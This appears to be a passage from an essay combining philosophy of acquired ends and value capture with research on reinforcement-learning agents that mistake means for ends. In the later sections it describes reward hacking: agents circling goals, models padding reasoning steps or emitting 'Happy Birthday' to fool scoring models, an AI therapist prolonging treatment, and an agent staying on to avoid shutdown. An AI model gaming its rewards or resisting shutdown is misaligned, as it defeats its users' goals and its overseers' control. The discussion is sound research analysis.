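In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a relative who planned a long European holiday with two old friends. She looked forward to museums, operas and long dinners, but her friends wore Fitbits, which count steps. They refused to go to the opera because it would not give them enough steps, and cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily goals. Nguyen suspects that they never consciously decided to value step counts so highly.

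Nguyen calls this "value capture". A person starts with rich values, or values that are still developing, and enters a setting that offers her a simpler version, usually a number. Then "the simplified version takes over", as Nguyen puts it in a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026). Nguyen's examples include likes on Twitter, citation rates and grade averages. Numbers have an advantage over richer values because they are easier to reason with and to defend to other people.

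When Alice comes to want vegetables for their own sake, she wants something that used to improve her health. A step count, by contrast, only records the walking that improves health, so someone who wants the number for its own sake can get it without walking.

We could find out what John wants by offering to fasten his Fitbit to a machine that shakes it. If he is happy to sit while the machine adds 10,000 steps to his total, the number has become his end. If he feels those steps don't count, he still wants the walking, or something it brings.

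On Nguyen's account, a person can use a simple measure without value capture if she chooses it, monitors how it is working and changes it when it no longer serves her richer values. Nguyen objects to measures that are outside this control.

However, people sometimes have good reason to make a simple measure hard to reconsider. A recovering alcoholic may count her days without a drink and refuse to discuss whether one glass at a wedding would do any harm. The count is much cruder than her reasons for giving up drinking, but she is safer if she doesn't weigh those reasons again at every party. After ten years, she may want to keep the count going for its own sake. This doesn't seem to be a mistake, because she would choose the same rule again when calm.

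It is also hard to call one value richer than another without taking sides. Nguyen's relative thought John and Shelley were missing the best of Europe. They might answer that they had never cared much for opera and walking had given them a purpose. Their step count would still be a crude measure of that purpose, but if they had thought about it and approved, it would be much harder to call them captured.

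### Wanting, liking and endorsing

Bruckner and Nguyen both rely on which wants people approve of when they think about them. Approving of a want is different from having it and from enjoying the thing wanted.

Wanting and liking can occur separately, even in rats. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson studied rats that had lost almost all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the parts of the brain that drive them to seek food. These rats would starve with food in front of them, yet when the experimenters put sugar water in their mouths, the rats licked their lips as healthy rats do. They still seemed to like sugar but no longer wanted it enough to eat. In Berridge and Robinson's theory of addiction, addicts can have the opposite problem and crave a drug they hardly enjoy.

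Allport quotes an alcoholic who had been confined without drink for months. His craving came back every three weeks and lasted several days, with cramps, nausea and shaking. The man describes it much like an illness and says nothing about enjoying a drink.

People also differ in whether they endorse what they want. In a 1971 essay, Frankfurt imagines two addicts who crave the same drug. One hates his craving and struggles against it without success. The other is glad of it, and would try to restore it if it began to fade. Both take the drug whenever they can, so their behaviour may be identical, but only the second wants to have the craving.

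Pleasure is a poor guide to whether an end is a mistake, because people can enjoy something without endorsing it, or the reverse. Someone might relish cruel gossip and wish she didn't. Allport's workman may endorse finishing a job properly, even when he loses money on it, without enjoying the work.

The compulsive hand-washer usually neither likes washing nor approves of how much she washes. She may not want it for its own sake either. Many people with this compulsion wash to relieve dread, so for them washing is a means, and they would gladly stop if the dread went away. Allport thinks that symptoms like hers can turn into independent motives. If he is right, washing could become one of her ends even if she never comes to like it or approve of it.

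### Can approval be mistaken too?

According to the reflective endorsement test, an acquired end is a mistake if the person would rather not have it when she thinks about it calmly and knows the relevant facts. The test plausibly counts the urges of the hand-washer and Frankfurt's struggling addict as mistakes, even though those urges pass Brandt's test if no amount of reflection weakens them.

The main objection is that people acquire their approval too. Suppose the miser's parents praised him for every coin he saved. He may have learned from that praise both to love saving and to admire thrift. We could ask whether he approves of admiring thrift, but his parents may have taught him that as well. We can repeat the question for each further level of approval, with no obvious place to stop.

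Frankfurt argues in his 1971 essay that a person can stop asking whether she wants to have a desire once she has committed herself decisively to it, since her commitment settles any further questions of the same kind. This may describe how people stop, but it doesn't show that they were right to stop there, because a fanatic can commit himself as decisively as anyone else.

It may be more useful to treat approval as evidence. A second newspaper report of a story adds little if its writer copied the first. Similarly, the miser's approval of his love of money adds little if both came from the same lessons and he has never been exposed to a different influence. Approval counts for more when it has lasted after the influences that produced it changed.

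The mother's approval may have lasted in this way. At first the law and the neighbours pressed her to look after her child. Allport suggests that in later years the neighbours may criticise her for indulging him, and the law may release her from any obligation. If she still thinks she is right to stand by him, she is now resisting the kind of pressure that once kept her at the task. Jayamma, as Nussbaum describes her, accepted her wages without ever having had the chance to earn a fair wage, so we can learn much less from her acceptance.

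This does not end the regress, because the mother could have learned her stubbornness somewhere too. But nobody can examine their values from a point of view that owes nothing to their upbringing. The same is true of beliefs. A pupil can still check her teacher's sums, even though she does so with the arithmetic the teacher taught her.

We also have to decide how much a person needs to know before her approval counts. If she knows too little, she may approve of something because of a false belief. But requiring her to know everything would be too strict, like requiring the man to learn every thought his future wife has ever had. A reasonable compromise is that she should know the facts that bear on what she values about the thing, including what she has to give up for it and how she came to want it.

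### Four verdicts

The table applies the four tests to the people from the start of the section. It assumes each now wants the thing for its own sake, which is doubtful for the hand-washer. "Suspect" means the test gives some reason to think the end is a mistake.

| | Would the want survive the facts? | Did a lack of options shape it? | Has a simple measure replaced a richer value? | Does the person approve of it? |
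|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miser | Unclear, since reflection might weaken his love of money or strengthen it | Suspect, because poverty left him little choice | Suspect, if the size of his hoard has replaced security | Sound, if he is proud of his thrift |
| Musician | Sound | Sound, unless pressure counts as a lack of options | Sound, unless prizes have replaced the music | Sound |
| Mother | Probably sound | Suspect, because law and custom held her to the task | Sound | Sound |
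| Hand-washer | Sound, if reflection cannot remove the urge | Sound | Sound | Suspect |

The tests agree only about the musician, and even his case needs some qualification. Nussbaum includes fear among the things that deform people's wants, and the musician was at first driven by fear of another humiliation. If starting from fear were enough to make an end suspect, many musicians would have reason to doubt their love of music.

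The hand-washer passes three of the four tests, though people agree most readily in her case that something is wrong. She agrees too, and she fails the endorsement test, the only one that depends on her own view. The mother fails only the test of options. Her case shows that a person can come to love something she had little choice about and be right to go on loving it.

These verdicts support using reflective endorsement as the main test and treating the other tests as reasons to look more closely at a person's approval. Two of them give such a reason in the miser's case. He could test his approval by spending one winter in a warm house, seeing his friends and paying for dinner. If he preferred this life, his pride in thrift would have been a poor guide to what he valued. If he went back to his cold house with relief, we would have better evidence that he really approves of his hoarding.

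Hubin suggests a simpler way to criticise an end, by asking whether it gets in the way of things the person cares about more. His example is a desire to watch the late show every night. The hand-washer's routine may take up hours of her day and damage her skin. Allport describes a businessman, already rich, who works himself into ill health, and sometimes back into poverty, to carry on with his plans. If he would rather be healthy than finish his plans, he has reason to want to care less about them, however he came to care about them.

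That leaves the miser who harms nobody, has tried spending and still prefers his hoard. Hubin would say the miser is making no mistake, because any basic desire, meaning one that does not depend on a further desire, gives a person some reason to act on it. Hubin imagines someone who has so often turned on a tap to get a cool drink that she now wants to turn on taps for its own sake. He thinks her wish is odd but still gives her some reason to turn on the tap.

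Parfit would disagree, because he thinks people can want things that are not worth wanting. Hubin discusses Parfit's example of a man who cares about his pain on every day except future Tuesdays. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit calls this pattern of concern irrational, since the day of the week is no reason to prefer the worse pain. Hubin replies that we can't give a reason for our basic desires any more than the man can for his.

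The man with the odd view of Tuesdays is easier to criticise than the miser. When Tuesday comes, he minds the agony as much as anyone would, so his earlier choice goes against what he then wants. The contented miser's choices may never go against what he later wants. To call him mistaken, we would have to say that money is not worth loving, whatever he thinks about it at any point in his life.

Even if Parfit is right about that, it does not follow that someone should take the miser's hoard away. Parfit accepts that people often have reasons to satisfy their desires because satisfying them would be pleasing or leaving them unsatisfied would be distressing. If the miser found his chest empty, he would suffer a real loss on Parfit's view as well as on Hubin's.

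## What happens when an AI system is rewarded for the means?

Emptying a contented miser's chest would take away one of his ends. A learning system can also make the opposite mistake and treat as an end something that a person wants only as a means. Although means usually lead to ends, an agent rewarded for the means may not reach the ends. Marklund and colleagues show this in an environment with only three states, in a paper published in the proceedings of the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence in March 2026.

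### Waiting, mending and fishing

They call the states the common state, the instrumental goal and the terminal goal. To illustrate, suppose an assistant plans the days of Woodworth's fisherman. On most days he waits on shore for the fish to arrive, which has a reward of 0, and each day there is a small chance ε that they do. He then spends a day mending his nets, which he dislikes (a reward of −1). The next day he lands a large catch worth M, then goes back to waiting. The assistant can take him through these steps as fast as possible, or keep him waiting or mending for as long as it likes.

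Suppose M is 20 and ε is 0.01. A full round takes an average of 100 days of waiting, plus one day of mending and one day at sea, and brings 20 − 1 = 19. The best the fisherman can do is therefore 19/102, or about 0.19 a day. In general, his best daily average is ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε). The worst he can do is mend nets every day, for an average of −1 a day.

Mending has a low reward but a high value, because a catch follows it. Over the two days of mending and fishing he earns 19, 18.63 more than he would over two average days. If we set the value of waiting at 0, mending is worth 18.63. The day of the catch is worth 20 − 0.19 = 19.81.

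Now suppose the assistant works from a proxy reward function, an estimate r̂ of the true reward function r. By Marklund and colleagues' definition, r̂ conflates reward with value V to degree β if

c × r̂ + k = (1 − β) × r + β × V

for some positive number c, some number k, and a β above 0 and at most 1. The constants c and k are there because doubling every reward, or adding 5 to each, does not change which plan is best. If c is 1 and k is 0, the proxy is a weighted average of reward and value, and β is the weight on value. At β = 0.07, a day of mending has a proxy reward of 0.93 × (−1) + 0.07 × 18.63 = 0.37.

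| Degree of conflation β | Proxy reward for a day of mending | Proxy average for fishing whenever possible | What the assistant plans | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.19 | Fishing whenever possible | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.20 | Fishing whenever possible | 0.19 |
| 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.20 | Mending every day | −1 |
| 1 | 18.63 | 0.38 | Mending every day | −1 |

The assistant switches to the worst possible plan when a day of mending has a higher proxy reward than the fisherman's average day under the good plan. Here this happens at a β of about 6.1%. The change comes without warning, since the assistant still plans his days perfectly at a β of 5%.

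When M is large and ε is small, mending has a proxy reward of about βM − 1 a day, and fishing whenever possible has one of about εM. The switch to mending therefore comes when β exceeds about 1/M + ε, which here is 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06. If a catch were worth 1,000 but came only once in about 1,000 days, conflation of 0.2% would be enough.

Marklund and colleagues' first theorem follows the same idea. For any fixed degree of conflation, however small, the agent ends up with an average of −1 once M is large enough and ε small enough. They prove this by working out the value of each state and showing that the proxy reward for staying at the means then exceeds the proxy average for going round. The bounds in the proof are loose, so for conflation of 6% it requires an M above 2,500, while the fisherman's assistant goes wrong at about 6% with an M of only 20.

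They trace the failure to two properties of the environment. First, high-reward states can't be visited often. The fisherman can land a catch on only about one day in 102. Second, some state has a high value but a reward well below average, and the agent can return to it as often as it likes, as the assistant can return to mending.

The first property matters a lot. If the fish arrived every day, a full round would take three days and bring 19, so mending would have a value of 6.33 and the catch 13.67. An assistant rewarded with these values would earn 6.33 a day from constant mending and (6.33 + 13.67)/3 = 6.67 a day from fishing, so it would still send him to sea.

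### How people's choices mislead a learner

Conflation can arise even if nobody intends to reward the means. The common method of learning from choices between clips, which Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, assumes that a person compares only the rewards inside the clips. But her choice also depends on what she expects to happen after each clip. Marklund and Van Roy therefore model her as adding the rewards in each clip to the value she assigns to the clip's final state. They call this total the bootstrapped return.

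Suppose she watches two clips that both start with the fisherman on shore. One ends with another day of waiting, and the other with him mending nets. She knows that a catch follows mending, so she almost always picks the second clip. As with the chess player's queens, the learner assigns a high reward to the means itself. Given enough choices to measure the strength of her preference, it will estimate that mending is worth 18.63 more than waiting, when it is really worth 1 less.

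The second theorem generalises this. Suppose the learner has unlimited data, each pair of clips shows two different single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states in a chain. The learned reward function will then equal the value function plus a constant, so reward and value are completely conflated. This happens because the learner can reproduce the person's choices exactly by using value as its reward, and any other reward function that reproduces them differs from value only by a constant.

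The third theorem combines this result with the three-state example. An agent that learns from such choices will stay at the means whenever M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.01 when ε is 0.01. The reward for the end no longer has to be large, because the learner has lost the true reward function altogether.

Longer clips contain more of the real rewards, so the learner recovers a mixture of reward and value from them. This helps somewhat, but the fisherman's assistant needs a mixture that is less than about 6% value. Marklund and Van Roy propose a learner that estimates reward and value separately, though Marklund and colleagues doubt that any method will separate them perfectly.

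People can also mislead a learner when they give direct feedback. In a 2015 study by Ho and colleagues, which Marklund and colleagues discuss, people often used rewards to show an agent how its action compared with the best one available. An agent that tried to maximize these rewards could learn to stay in states that were worth nothing. Someone teaching a robot to reach a door might praise every step towards it and say little about steps away. The robot could then get more praise by pacing back and forth than by going through the door.

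### A bicycle, a boat and a ladder

Engineers encountered this problem long before anyone proved theorems about it, and Marklund and colleagues recount several cases. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to steer a bicycle and rewarded it for moving closer to a goal. It learned to circle the goal, moving closer and then away, without ever arriving. In 2016 Amodei and Clark described an agent in a boat-racing game that earned reward for hitting targets along the course. It drove in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly without finishing the lap.

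People had written those reward functions by hand, but in 2018 Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games with reward functions learned from human feedback. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder to get a key. The learned function rewarded it for reaching the top rung and kept rewarding it there, so it stayed indefinitely instead of completing the level, which would have ended the game.

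In another of their games, *Private Eye*, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, instead of jumping up to catch him. Sometimes it did jump, but missed. Marklund and colleagues think the learned reward function also rewarded nearly catching the suspect, which they regard as a separate error. A near miss, unlike standing below the window, is not a means to catching him.

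Nobody came to harm in these cases. To suggest how the same dynamic could matter more, Marklund and colleagues describe two hypothetical ones.

The first example concerns a patient like the compulsive hand-washer. In the standard treatment, therapists ask such patients not to wash, at first for perhaps a minute and later for much longer. Suppose a company trains an AI therapist on a reward function learned from choices between transcripts of professional sessions. The function is likely to reward the short abstentions, since they are steps towards recovery. But a patient who recovers stops coming, and the rewards stop too. The AI therapist could earn more reward by asking for one-minute abstentions week after week. Marklund and colleagues accept that a well-meaning company would notice and correct this. They worry that the system would then settle on some other means, which the company would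 also have to correct.

In the second, an agent's task is to shut itself down. Steps towards shutting down are means to that goal, so a conflated reward function rewards them. The agent can then earn more reward by staying on and repeating these steps. It has no other goals, so this case differs from the argument, made by many researchers, that an AI system may resist shutdown because it can't achieve its other goals once it is off.

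### Paying for progress

It would be a pity if designers could never reward progress. An agent that earns nothing until the catch may take a very long time to discover nets. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to reward progress without changing which plans are best, a method called potential-based reward shaping. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which says roughly how close the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

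F(s, s′) = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 by which the agent scales down its rewards for each step of delay.

Suppose γ is 1 and the bicycle's potential rises by 1 for every metre it gets closer to the goal. The agent earns 10 for riding 10 metres closer and loses 10 for riding back. A full circle earns nothing, so the agent has no reason to keep circling.

The numbers that ruined the fisherman's schedule become harmless when the assistant uses them as potentials. The potentials are 0 for waiting, 18.63 for mending and 19.81 for the catch. Going from waiting to mending earns a bonus of 18.63, and going on to the catch earns about 1.19 more. Returning to shore subtracts 19.81, which cancels both bonuses. The assistant earns a bonus for reaching the means but not for staying there, so a second day of mending brings only the true reward of −1.

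*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that the best plans stay the same even if the potentials are wrong or change during training. In tasks that end, however, every final state must have a potential of zero. Otherwise an agent could prefer one ending to another because of a bonus that is never cancelled. When this condition holds, all the bonuses in an episode add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. *TACO* (2026), a paper on training language models to use tools, points out that this total is the same whatever the agent does, so it can't change how plans rank.

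Many systems reward progress without this protection. Some developers now ask a language model to write the reward function. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that the guarantee does not cover two well-known systems of this kind, Text2Reward and Eureka, so a bad suggestion from the language model can change which behaviour is best. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) compares two common kinds of bonus. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone may still lead the agent to take a detour, but a bonus for every step is worse because it can reward the agent for putting off finishing.

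### Rewarding good decisions

A reward function can also measure how good each decision was. The optimal advantage of an action is what the person can expect after it minus what she could expect after the best action. The best action scores 0 and every other action scores less. If the fisherman's nets are ready, sending him to sea has an advantage of 0, and making him mend for another day has an advantage of −1.19. Value is a disastrous reward for mending because it is large and positive, whereas the negative advantage of another day's mending gives the assistant a reason to stop.

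Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) prove in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that an agent rewarded with the exact optimal advantage will still choose the best plans. They also show that using this reward amounts to potential-based shaping with the optimal value function as the potential. They think that people judge clips by how good the decisions in them were, and that a learner built on the common assumption therefore ends up with an approximation of advantage.

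This apparent contradiction of Marklund and colleagues' second theorem arises because the two groups attach reward to different things. Marklund and colleagues' learner can reward only states, so it rewards being at the nets. Knox's learner can reward an action in a state, so it can give going to the nets a different reward from staying there.

An approximation of advantage is less safe than the exact function. Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel, and the true advantage is 0 for a useful step and −1 for a wasted one. A learner that compares clips of equal length can't detect an error that makes every score too high by 2, because the error adds the same amount to both clips. With that error, a useful step earns 2 and a wasted one earns 1. The robot can then earn 1 per step forever by walking in circles, whereas delivering the parcel ends its rewards. If every score is too low, the robot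 will try to finish, which is fine for delivering parcels but bad for a task that should continue.

Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grids, with computer-generated preferences. They compared agents that added up the learned scores as reward with agents that took the best-scoring action in each state. In the robot's case, the second kind would deliver the parcel, since 2 is more than 1. The two kinds performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which would do better from whether the agent could find a loop with a positive total and whether the best plan was to finish. Including clips that continued past the end of the task with no further reward reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

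Conflation is also much less harmful in agents that look only one step ahead. Suppose the fisherman's assistant mistakes value for reward but only picks the best state for tomorrow. From the shore it chooses mending, and from mending it chooses the catch, since 19.81 is more than 18.63, so it still plans his days perfectly. The harm comes from adding up value over many days as if he earned it again each day. Knox and colleagues point out that the developers of ChatGPT and similar early systems trained them to make each reply score well by itself, without adding up rewards over a conversation. This may be one reason conflation did little visible damage there. An agent trained to maximise its total reward over a long task does not have that protection.

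### Rewarding steps of reasoning

Language models allow a larger-scale test, because they solve hard problems by writing out steps of reasoning, which are means to the final answer. Developers can reward a model only for a correct answer, or they can also reward each step, usually with scores from a second model called a process reward model. A model gives only one final answer but can write many steps, so the task roughly shares the two properties of the fisherman's problem.

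Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small model on mathematics problems, rewarding it for both correct answers and individual steps. It did worse than a model rewarded only for correct answers, because it had learned to write many short steps that were harmless but useless, such as "Understand pattern", and eventually steps of a single word or emoji. One such solution received a total reward of 146, when the reward for a correct answer was 1. Gao and colleagues got training to work by limiting the total. One of their methods rewards only the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps, so that most of the rewards cancel, as with potential-based shaping.

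In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) also blame adding up step scores. In their experiments, summing the scores trained a model to write steps that planned a solution and to avoid steps that attempted one, because attempts could contain mistakes. Training collapsed after 25 updates. By the 80th update, the model averaged about 30% on five mathematics tests, down from 39.5% before training.

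They then scored each solution by its worst step. Adding a step can't raise that score, so the model gained nothing by padding its solutions.

| Training of the same 7-billion-parameter model | Average score on five tests |
|---|---|
| None | 39.5% |
| Correct answers only | 48.3% |
| Worst step only | 49.3% |
| Worst step, plus correct answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

The models that learned from step scores also needed only about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on one of the tests. But with step scores alone, the model began to cheat after about 270 updates. It gave replies such as "Happy Birthday", which the scoring model rated highly because its input did not show that nothing would follow. The small share of checked answers prevented this.

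This last failure is a plain scoring error, not conflation, because a birthday greeting is not a means to solving anything. Much of the trouble with process reward models also comes from scoring errors. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained models on step scores alone and got scores above 0.9 with fewer than 4% of answers correct. Useless repetition of correct steps is closer to what Marklund and colleagues describe. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) reports another failure closer to their description, in which models split one step into many to collect more reward.

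Some developers have given up on step rewards. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek dropped process reward models early in its work on the reasoning model R1. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step or judge whether one was correct, and it expected models to exploit the scores. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports experiments with many kinds of step reward on models of three sizes, and none of the rewards helped.

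Others have had more success by rewarding progress. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) argues that a step should earn reward for how much it raises the chance of a correct answer (its advantage), rather than for how high that chance already is. Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026) use the shaping formula this way in *SHAPE*. They estimate the potential of a partial solution by having the model complete it several times and counting how often it gets the right answer. Compared with training on final answers alone, their method raised accuracy by about three percentage points on average and shortened solutions by about 30%.

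Ai and colleagues wanted shorter solutions, so they deliberately gave up the guarantee that shaping leaves the best plan unchanged and lowered γ for longer passages of reasoning. A short passage that raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.7 earns a bonus of about 0.3, while a very long passage with the same effect and a γ of 0.9 earns 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.23. They also criticise an earlier method that rewards the gap between the final result and the model's current chance of success, arguing that a model could earn more by getting into difficulty and then recovering.

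Another option is to require good steps for a reward without rewarding the steps themselves. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes a scheme that rewards a correct answer only if every step is also correct, so a model can't increase its reward by adding steps. For agents on longer tasks, *MileGPO* (2026) rewards milestones according to how well final results support them, and attributes its gains to this weighting.

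One result seems to go against Marklund and colleagues. *ProcessThinker* (2026) scores each step by how often the model can reach the right answer from there, which estimates the step's value. A version trained on these scores alone averaged 59.7% on four video reasoning tests, while a version also rewarded for the end, a correct answer, averaged 57.9%. But the method averages the scores instead of adding them up and allows only a few steps (six by default), so the model can't linger at a promising step as the fisherman's assistant can linger at the nets.

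Changes in the number of steps don't always come from the reward for steps. *ExpRL* (2026) found that a model trained with process rewards almost stopped dividing its work into steps, and traced this mainly to a limit on length. Most of these experiments used small models and problems with answers that a computer can check. They support the view that rewarding means without a limit is dangerous, but none of them measured how far means were conflated with ends.

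### How far the example reaches

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their first and third theorems cover only the three-state example. Nobody has yet proved a general result for complex environments that share its two properties. Their strict definition of conflation also requires the proxy to be an exact mixture of reward and value, with the same weight on value in every state. They expect that real learned reward functions won't meet this definition but will still reward the agent for anticipated rewards in some looser way. They leave defining that looser way to future work, so nobody can yet measure whether a real system is above or below its own equivalent of 6%.

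The theorems also describe an agent that finds the best plan for its proxy. A less capable assistant might never discover that it can keep the fisherman mending. In a later paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe that most known cases of agents exploiting their rewards are benign and that designers can usually correct the objective. They also give conditions under which an extremely capable agent that pursues a fixed, imperfect objective about outcomes will cause a catastrophe, even though simple or random behaviour would be safe. That result does not depend on conflation, but it is a reason not to be too reassured by the ladder and boat examples.

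For acquired ends, the most important assumption is that mending nets has a true reward of −1 and always will. Suppose the fisherman changes in the way Woodworth described, and now gets 0.5 from a day of mending. If he mends every day he averages 0.5, and if he goes to sea whenever he can he averages 20.5/102, or about 0.2. Mending every day was the worst possible schedule for him and is now the best, so an engineer who corrected the assistant for keeping him at his nets would be taking away what he wants most. He would choose mending over another day of waiting both before and after the change, so only his choice between mending and going to sea would reveal it.

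## Can a reward learner tell an acquired end from a means?

Two fishermen, Tom and Ned, use the same kind of assistant. Tom dislikes mending nets and does it only for the catch that follows. Ned began that way but has come to love mending for its own sake. Tom values a day of waiting at 0, a day of mending at −1 and a day with a catch at 20. Ned values the same days at 0, 18.63 and 19.81.

To learn what Tom and Ned want, the assistant shows each of them pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair start in the same place and cover a single step, such as going from the shore to the nets. Tom thinks ahead, so he scores a clip by the value of the place where it ends. Ned scores only what the clip shows, as the common method of reward learning assumes everyone does. Both men give 18.63 to a clip that ends at the nets, Tom because a catch will follow and Ned because he loves mending.

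Their choices are therefore identical. In the usual model, a person picks the better of two clips with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference between their scores. Both men almost always prefer mending to more waiting, and they prefer a day at sea to another day of mending about 77% of the time, because d is about 1.19 for that pair.

Marklund and colleagues prove in their second theorem that a learner that sees only such single steps learns the person's end-of-clip scores, plus a constant, as its reward function. The theorem holds regardless of where the scores come from, so the assistant learns the same function from both men.

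| | Tom | Ned |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards for waiting, mending and a catch | 0, −1, 20 | 0, 18.63, 19.81 |
| Learned rewards | 0, 18.63, 19.81 | 0, 18.63, 19.81 |
| What the assistant plans | Mending every day | Mending every day |
| His true daily average under that plan | −1 | 18.63 |
| His true daily average if he fishes whenever possible | 0.19 | 0.38 |

The plan is the worst possible for Tom and the best possible for Ned. More comparisons of the same kind would not help, because the theorem already assumes unlimited data.

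The example works only because the men also differ in how they judge clips. If the assistant knew that Tom looks ahead and knew what he expects, it could calculate his rewards from his values. The reward of a state equals its value, minus the expected value of the next state, plus the long-run average reward. For Tom's nets that is 18.63 − 19.81 + 0.19, which is −1 allowing for rounding. But if the assistant assumed that Ned looks ahead too, it would conclude that he also dislikes mending, and send him to sea.

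### Separating goals from beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy designed their method for people who think ahead but may be wrong about what will happen. They score a clip by its bootstrapped return, the rewards inside it plus the value the person assigns to its last state:

r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(s_{T−1}) + V(s_T)

The learner estimates r and V separately from her choices, so V can be badly mistaken without spoiling the estimate of r.

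Comparing single steps from the same starting point still doesn't help here, because the starting point's reward cancels and only V remains. Longer clips can distinguish Tom from Ned. Suppose one clip shows a man waiting for one day, mending for two and then reaching the catch, and another shows him waiting for two days, mending for one and reaching the same catch. Tom and Ned each expect the same future after either clip, so each man's choice depends only on whether he would rather spend the extra day mending or waiting. Tom picks the clip with more waiting about 73% of the time, while Ned almost always picks the one with more mending. This comparison is much like a devaluation test, since it holds the result fixed and varies the activity.

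The method assumes that one reward function captures how the person ranks endless futures. It also assumes that she prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following it, and that she imagines every future in the same consistent way. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under these assumptions, some pair of r and V fits all her choices, and the r in any such pair ranks futures as she does. The proof also requires her to believe that no clip affects her long-run average, which rules out choices she expects to change her life permanently.

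The method was tested on two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One knew that the robot couldn't pass through walls, while the other thought it would come out on the opposite side and so overrated the corners. The learner recovered the same reward function from both. When the two clips in each comparison ended in different squares, it needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster when both clips ended in the same square. Real people won't answer thousands of questions about something like dinner, and they may not follow the model as these simulated people did.

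The method also cannot represent a reward function that changes. Suppose Tom gradually comes to like mending, so that its reward rises from −1 to 0.5. He used to pick the clip with the extra day of mending 27% of the time and now picks it 62% of the time. If half the records date from before the change, the assistant sees an average of about 45% and infers a reward of −0.22, which is wrong for Tom both before and after the change. It then sends him to sea whenever it can, although he would now be better off mending every day.

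The assistant could discard old records if it knew when Tom changed. It could also treat "Tom in his first year" and "Tom after ten years of mending" as different states and learn a reward for each, but it would then have fewer choices to learn each reward from. Marklund and Van Roy assume that reward depends only on the state the learner observes. They call this a strong assumption and leave relaxing it to later work.

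*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people whose choices change over time, such as a film-watcher who tries several genres before finding that she likes thrillers best. It assumes that her true reward function stays the same and that she is only discovering it. If her choices merely approach the best ones on average, a reward learner can identify her favourite option, but no algorithm is guaranteed to find out how much she values the others. If she also picks each option at a rate that reflects how much she thinks it is worth, and her estimates converge to the true values, a reward learner can recover those values too.

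A woman who discovers that she always liked vegetables looks much the same to an observer as one who has come to like them. A learner built on Abdel Sadek's assumption would treat the second woman's early choices as mistakes, although they were right for her at the time.

### One behaviour, many reward functions

Most assistants will learn mainly from Alice's actions rather than from clips. Inferring a reward function from someone's actions is called inverse reinforcement learning. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which reward functions cannot be told apart using various kinds of data, even when the data is unlimited.

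If Alice usually picks the better option and sometimes slips, two kinds of change to her reward can't be detected from her behaviour. One is potential-based shaping, which lets engineers reward progress without changing the best plan. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) also explains that a bonus that doesn't affect behaviour can't be detected from it. The other is moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping their average the same.

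Together, these two changes can turn a means into an end. Suppose eating vegetables is worth 0 to Alice in itself, and the health that follows nine times in ten is worth 10. We add a bonus of 9 when she eats them and subtract it afterwards, whether or not she stays healthy. The reward after the meal now averages 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, so we can replace it with 0 in every case. The resulting reward function assigns 9 to eating vegetables and 0 to the health they bring, and it predicts the same behaviour as the original.

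An assistant that only helps Alice live as she already does could use either function. The two functions recommend different things only when the supplement changes which actions lead to which outcomes. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards can depend on an action's outcome, the learned reward for an action could take any value in a new environment where its consequences differ. They suggest combining data from several environments, which is also how a devaluation test works.

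*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that if a person is slightly mistaken about her goal, this does limited harm to how well the learned reward function works in other settings. But the method does not apply to people who always choose the best option, because it relies on how often they choose other options.

The problem gets worse if the assistant doesn't know what Alice believes or how patient she is. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey how economists and computer scientists have dealt with this. By their count, a problem as small as the fisherman's, with three states and two actions, has 22 unknowns, and behaviour supplies only 3.

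They also describe a reward function that fits any behaviour perfectly by setting each option's reward to the logarithm of how often the person chooses it. If Alice picks vegetables 90% of the time and ice cream 10%, vegetables get a reward of −0.11 and ice cream gets −2.30. Under this reward function, everything she does is an end to the extent that she does it, and nothing is a means.

### Wants and mistakes

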